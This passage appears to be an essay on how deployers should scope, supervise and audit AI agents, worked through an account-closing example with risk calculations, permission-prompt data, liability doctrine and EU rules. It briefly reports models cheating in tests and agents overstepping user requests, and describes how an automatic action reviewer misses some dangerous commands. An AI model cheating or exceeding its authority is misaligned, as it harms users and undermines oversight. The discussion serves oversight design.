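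A deployer shouldn't rely on either document in place of setting its own limits. They describe behavior the developers aim for in training, and models do not always behave as intended. South and colleagues consider natural-language rules too unreliable to be the only safeguard where security matters. The rules are still useful to a drafter, because an agent trained to look for a scope, a stopping time and instructions on when to ask will make better use of an approval that contains them.

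### The account-closing approval, rewritten

A fuller version of the company's approval might read:

1. The agent will lock every account that nobody has logged into for 12 months, and permanently delete the customer's files 90 days after locking it. It must leave an account open if the login records for those months are incomplete.
2. The purpose is to free storage that holds files nobody wants. If the agent finds signs that somebody still wants an account, it must leave the account open and report it.
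3. The agent may not alter login records, close accounts for any other reason, or use any password or token except the one issued for this task.
4. The agent may lock no more than 100 accounts a day and 10,000 in total. If one customer has more than five accounts on the list, a person decides about all of them.
5. The agent must email each owner 30 days before locking an account. A person decides if the email bounces, if the account belongs to an organization, or if anyone has viewed its contents in the past year.
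6. This approval ends on June 30, 2027. It is suspended as soon as the company confirms that a closure has destroyed records an owner needed.
7. The head of customer operations approves this class of closures and will answer complaints about it. The engineer on duty can stop the agent at any time.

The authorization orders the agent to lock "every" qualifying account, so the agent has little to select. Twitter overlooked the accounts of dead people whose friends were still reading their posts, which the views in the fifth clause would have caught. The five-account limit addresses the concentrated risk that arises when one owner, such as a hospital group, has many dormant accounts. Software can enforce the caps, the expiry date and the password restriction, but the second clause depends on the model's judgment.

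Now suppose the conditions for human review pick out 1,000 of the 20,000 accounts each year, and that this 5% carries 90% of the risk. The company had expected two harmful closures a year. About 1.8 of them would be among the 1,000, or 1 in every 556 accounts. The other 19,000 closures remain automatic and carry an expected 0.2 harms, or about 1 in every 95,000. The chance of at least one harm among the automatic closures is

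1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 18%

compared with 86% when the agent closed all 20,000 accounts by itself.

If each review takes five minutes and an hour of staff time costs $40, the 1,000 reviews take 83 hours and cost about $3,300 a year. If each affected owner loses $5,000 on average, the reviews could prevent up to $9,000 of harm, so they are worth their cost if reviewers catch at least 37% of the harmful cases. Reviewing the other 19,000 accounts would cost about $63,000 and prevent at most $1,000 of harm. The value of review therefore depends mainly on choosing the right accounts, and then on how carefully reviewers check them.

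These figures leave out the benefit of the warning emails and of keeping the files for 90 days. If those precautions already prevent three-quarters of the losses, the reviews can prevent at most 0.45 losses a year, worth $2,250, which is less than they cost. The company might then keep human review only for accounts where a mistake would cost far more than $5,000, such as a hospital's. It could also keep all the reviews and pay the difference, since it keeps the savings from the closures while the owners bear the losses.

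The company will have trouble confirming that 5% of accounts carry 90% of the risk, because at about one complaint a year it would need a decade to collect ten. It will have to judge the risk mainly by what the accounts contain and who still uses them, so the accuracy of the 18% figure depends on that judgment.

### Whether narrow classes bring back constant prompts

Each added limit seems to give the agent another reason to stop and ask. South and colleagues call the result "prompt fatigue", in which users grant permissions without proper review. *Toward a Science of Intent* counts needless escalation as a failure and calls an agent that escalates everything "safe but unusable".

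The objection applies to approvals that send every doubtful case to a person, but an agent that reaches a limit can often do nothing instead. Leaving one dormant account open costs the company a few cents in storage, so the agent can skip hundreds of doubtful accounts and report them in one list. It needs a prompt answer only when acting and waiting could both cause harm, as when a security agent finds a computer that may be under attack. Even then, the deployer can approve a reversible step in advance. The same paper suggests letting such an agent isolate the machine but not delete its data.

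The review workload in the example is also manageable. A thousand reviews a year is about four per working day, compared with eighty if the company approved each closure separately. If reviewers give the same answer to the same kind of account month after month, the company can turn that answer into a rule when it renews the approval. Some classes of work will still produce too many requests for review, because their dangerous cases are common and look just like the safe ones. Such a class is not ready for approval, even with more careful wording.

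### Whether detailed limits only move blame

A critic might say that long authorizations mainly protect the people who write them. A company could forbid its agent to "harm customers", take no steps to prevent harm, and point to the prohibition when something goes wrong. The critic might suspect something similar of payment mandates, because AP2's original version says that the extra evidence would support merchants in disputes, and its list of scenarios begins with a customer who falsely reports fraud to get a refund.

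Some limits do deserve this suspicion, and two checks help to identify them. The first is whether anything happens when the agent reaches the limit. Software that enforces a cap of 100 closures a day will block the 101st, but an instruction to respect customers' interests may not block anything. The second is whether the limit costs the deployer money. Keeping deleted files for 90 days costs the company $3,000 a year, which it would be unlikely to spend just for appearances. A clause that fails both checks deserves no weight when someone decides how much to blame the company.

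Detailed limits can also count against the company that wrote them. A memo recording that 5% of accounts carry most of the risk proves that the company knew about the risk. If the company then lets the agent close those accounts without review, the memo is evidence of recklessness. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer a vague approval and no memo. The rules on negligence and wilful blindness reduce this temptation but don't remove it, because it is often easier to prove that a company knew of a risk than that it should have known.

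*Toward a Science of Intent* concedes that a harmful policy can authorize harmful action. Its formulas make an approval easier to inspect but cannot make it fair. Anyone reviewing an approval after a harm should therefore ask which clause could have changed the outcome for the person who complained. If the approval had required a warning email or a 90-day recovery period, the owner who lost her records could have answered the email or asked for her files back. Naming the manager who approved the closures would have given her someone to complain to but would not have saved the files.

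## Supervising the agent after approval

The company's rewritten approval names a manager who answers complaints and an engineer who can stop the agent. They can protect people's files only if they find out what the agent is doing. An approval that was reasonable in January can be indefensible by June, because a deployer is more at fault the more it learns, and if it knows the agent has departed from the approval and lets that stand, it may ratify the departure. Circumstances can also change without prompting a complaint, such as when the supplier replaces the model behind the agent.

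### What the deployer still has to do

Someone has to read the records, because weekly totals are not enough. Suppose an employee checks 50 of each week's 385 closures against the rule. If the agent has begun closing a tenth of the accounts too early, the week's sample is more than 99% likely to include at least one of them. The sample is much less likely to catch rare losses like the owner's. If 1 closure in 10,000 does harm, a year's sample of 2,600 closures has only about a 23% chance of including a harmful one. Sampling therefore shows whether the agent follows the rule, but evidence that the rule itself is bad will come mainly from complaints.

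Only about half of the owners who lose records complain, so each complaint probably represents two losses. If the owner who complained kept tax records for a small business, staff should look for other business accounts that the agent has locked in the past 90 days, while the company can still restore them. The manager can also use this finding to narrow the class, excluding business accounts and letting the other closures continue. If nobody can say how her account differed from the rest, narrower wording will not prevent the next loss, so the manager should add a general precaution, such as a longer recovery period, or withdraw the approval.

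The company must also restore what files it can from backups and pay for the rest. It owes this to every affected owner, including those who never complained. A company that compensates only those who complain saves about half the cost by leaving the others uninformed.

### Negligent selection and negligent supervision

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) applies two grounds of liability from American law to AI agents. Negligent selection, or negligent hiring, is failing to take reasonable care in choosing an agent who then harms a third party. In one of the paper's examples, a store manager hires a known heavy drinker to make deliveries, and he assaults customers in their homes. Negligent supervision is failing to train or control an agent. In the paper's example, an auction house fails to control its security guards, who injure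 customers while removing them from the premises.

Both are the principal's own fault. They differ from vicarious liability, under which a principal is liable for an agent's wrongdoing because of their relationship, even if the principal took care.

In published tests, some models cheated when they could not reach a goal honestly. A company that gives one of those models a difficult goal and wide access is in much the same position as the store manager. When an agent, rather than the deployer, selects other agents to do parts of its job, Gabison and Xian would usually treat a bad choice as a failure of supervision. Riskier tasks need more supervision. Gabison and Xian think an agent that designs a public library and orders the materials needs more than one that books a holiday. By the same reasoning, an agent that permanently deletes files needs more than one that only locks accounts.

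The failure must also have caused the harm. Reading the logs would not have saved the first owner's records, because her closure looked like all the others. An owner who loses records after the company has ignored her complaint has a much stronger claim. Gabison and Xian add that if a system is too complex or opaque, a court may decide that the harm "speaks for itself" and infer carelessness from it. So a deployer that keeps poor logs cannot count on the lack of evidence to protect it.

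These doctrines developed for human agents, and some lawyers would treat a harmful AI agent as a defective product instead. Gabison and Xian discuss only legal liability. But the duties to choose and supervise with care make moral sense whether a court treats the AI as an agent or as a product.

### What users do with permission prompts

Much of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of approval prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. By then, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

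Users were more critical of plans, refusing 39% of the time when Claude Code described what it was going to do and asked for approval. Approving a plan is closer to approving a class of actions than to approving a single command, so people may give more thought to a class than to an instance they see after many others. But users can also reject a plan because they dislike the approach, without seeing any danger in it.

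Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise, letting the agent run and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%). People who interrupt are watching the agent, but mostly to get the work done properly, which may not help them notice harm to somebody else.

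These records cannot show whether anyone read a prompt before accepting it. A very high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. In the account-closing example, about 1.8 of the 1,000 accounts sent for review each year would be harmful to close, so a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of the closures, while one who never looked would approve 100%.

Anthropic also estimated that 73% of the actions agents took through its public API had some human involvement, and that 0.8% were irreversible. Claude classified the actions from the context available to it, so the 73% figure misses any review customers did elsewhere. It may also include actions where a person only clicked "approve". Both figures cover only Anthropic's models, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering.

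Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The model that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

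The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so developers protecting a live database might do better. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskier work. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of prompts. He points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and asks for more independent confirmation. The request is fair because Anthropic sells the product it was testing.

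The automatic reviewer can read too much into a vague approval, which is a different mistake from that of a tired person who doesn't look at the command at all. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping, it missed 17%, usually because it detected the danger but misclassified the user's request as consent. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without saying that it could overwrite the change's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

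### How much imperfect review helps

The company's estimate of 0.2 harmful closures a year assumed that reviewers would catch every dangerous case among the 1,000 accounts sent to them. If they catch only a share c, the expected number of harms per year is

0.2 + 1.8(1 − c)

and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−h), where h is that expected number.

| Share of dangerous cases caught | Expected harms a year | Chance of at least one |
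|---|---|---|
| All | 0.2 | 18% |
| 89%, like auto mode's reviewer | 0.4 | 33% |
| Half | 1.1 | 67% |
| 13.6%, like the testers | 1.8 | 83% |
| None | 2.0 | 86% |

At the testers' rate, the reviews would prevent about $1,200 of losses a year and cost $3,300. The company's reviewers should do better, because they see about four accounts a day and have five minutes for each. But the company has no reason to assume they catch everything.

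Adding more reviews could increase harm. Suppose the company sends all 20,000 accounts to the same reviewers, and the extra work lowers their catch rate from 50% to 40%. Expected harms would rise from 1.1 to 1.2 a year, even though a person would have approved every closure.

### When the reviewer takes the blame

If a harmful closure gets past a reviewer, her name is next to it in the log. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a failure and protecting the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

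One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also chosen not to shut the reactor down despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. The operators did make mistakes, but the plant's design and the managers' decisions made those mistakes much more likely.

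Elish found the same pattern in the case of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian, and that the safety features Volvo had built into the car were disabled while Uber's software was driving.

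Someone who reviews hundreds of approval prompts can be in a similar position. Suppose an employee has to review 400 account closures in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each. Her screen shows only an account number and a last login date, and she has no power to pause the agent. She could not tell which owners still needed their files, however hard she concentrated, so the company would be using her as a crumple zone if it blamed her for a loss.

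A reviewer with enough time, information and authority is not in that position. If she can see that an account belongs to a hospital and company policy tells her to refer it, she is at fault for approving the closure without looking. Gabison and Xian discuss *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge punished the lawyers and their firm. The lawyers could have looked the cases up, and they kept defending the citations for weeks after the judge asked to see the cases.

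A reviewer who had the necessary information but missed it on her three-hundredth prompt of the day is harder to judge. Most people would have missed it too, but that doesn't fully excuse her, because a whole profession can be careless. Still, the testers' drop from 17% to 5% suggests that workload matters, and her employer sets her workload. Employers have had public warning of this since Anthropic published that result in August 2026. A developer who clicks through prompts from his own agent has less of an excuse, because he can change the settings or take a break.

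### The European Union's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act makes several of these conditions legal duties for organizations that deploy "high-risk" AI systems, such as many used in hiring or credit assessment. Closing dormant accounts probably would not count as high-risk. Under *Article 26* of the Act, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and report serious incidents immediately. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. For many high-risk systems, they must also tell people that the system makes or assists in decisions about them.

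Deployers must keep the system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for dormant accounts, whose owners may not look for their files for a year or more.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that a system allow its overseers to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A reviewer therefore needs a working stop button from the provider and the deployer's permission to use it.

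These duties do not apply yet. The rules for listed uses such as hiring were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, the date is August 2, 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private employer could therefore deploy a hiring system in November 2027 and avoid these duties as long as its design stayed much the same, though the exemption would not make careless supervision more reasonable.

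### How an auditor can tell real supervision from formal supervision

The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions, as opposed to being a procedural formality. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organizational chart does not prove oversight. It recommends evidence such as a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. For the account closures, an auditor could look for these signs.

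| What to check | Sign of formal supervision | Sign of real supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Approvals follow one another within seconds. | Reviewers spend longer on difficult accounts. |
| Information | The screen shows an account number and a date. | The screen shows what the closure would delete and who has viewed it. |
| Authority | Reviewers must ask a manager before stopping the agent. | Reviewers can stop the agent, and the log shows what happened when they did. |
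| Refusals | The agent skips the account, and nothing else changes. | Repeated refusals lead the company to revise the rule. |
| Complaints | Customer service pays the owner and closes the case. | The manager who approved the class reads the complaint and looks for similar losses. |
| Incident reports | The report names the reviewer who clicked "approve". | The report also examines the workload, the screen and the approval. |

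A company can arrange some of these signs for show, so the auditor should also test the reviewers with planted cases. Real dangerous cases are too rare for this, at fewer than two a year, but the auditor could add 40 realistic test accounts to the 1,000 that reviewers see in a year, without telling them which ones are tests. Reviewers who catch half of the dangerous cases would stop about 20 of the 40 test closures, while reviewers who do no better than Anthropic's testers would stop about five. If they stop close to five, the auditor should examine the workload and the screen before recommending new reviewers, who might do no better under the same conditions.
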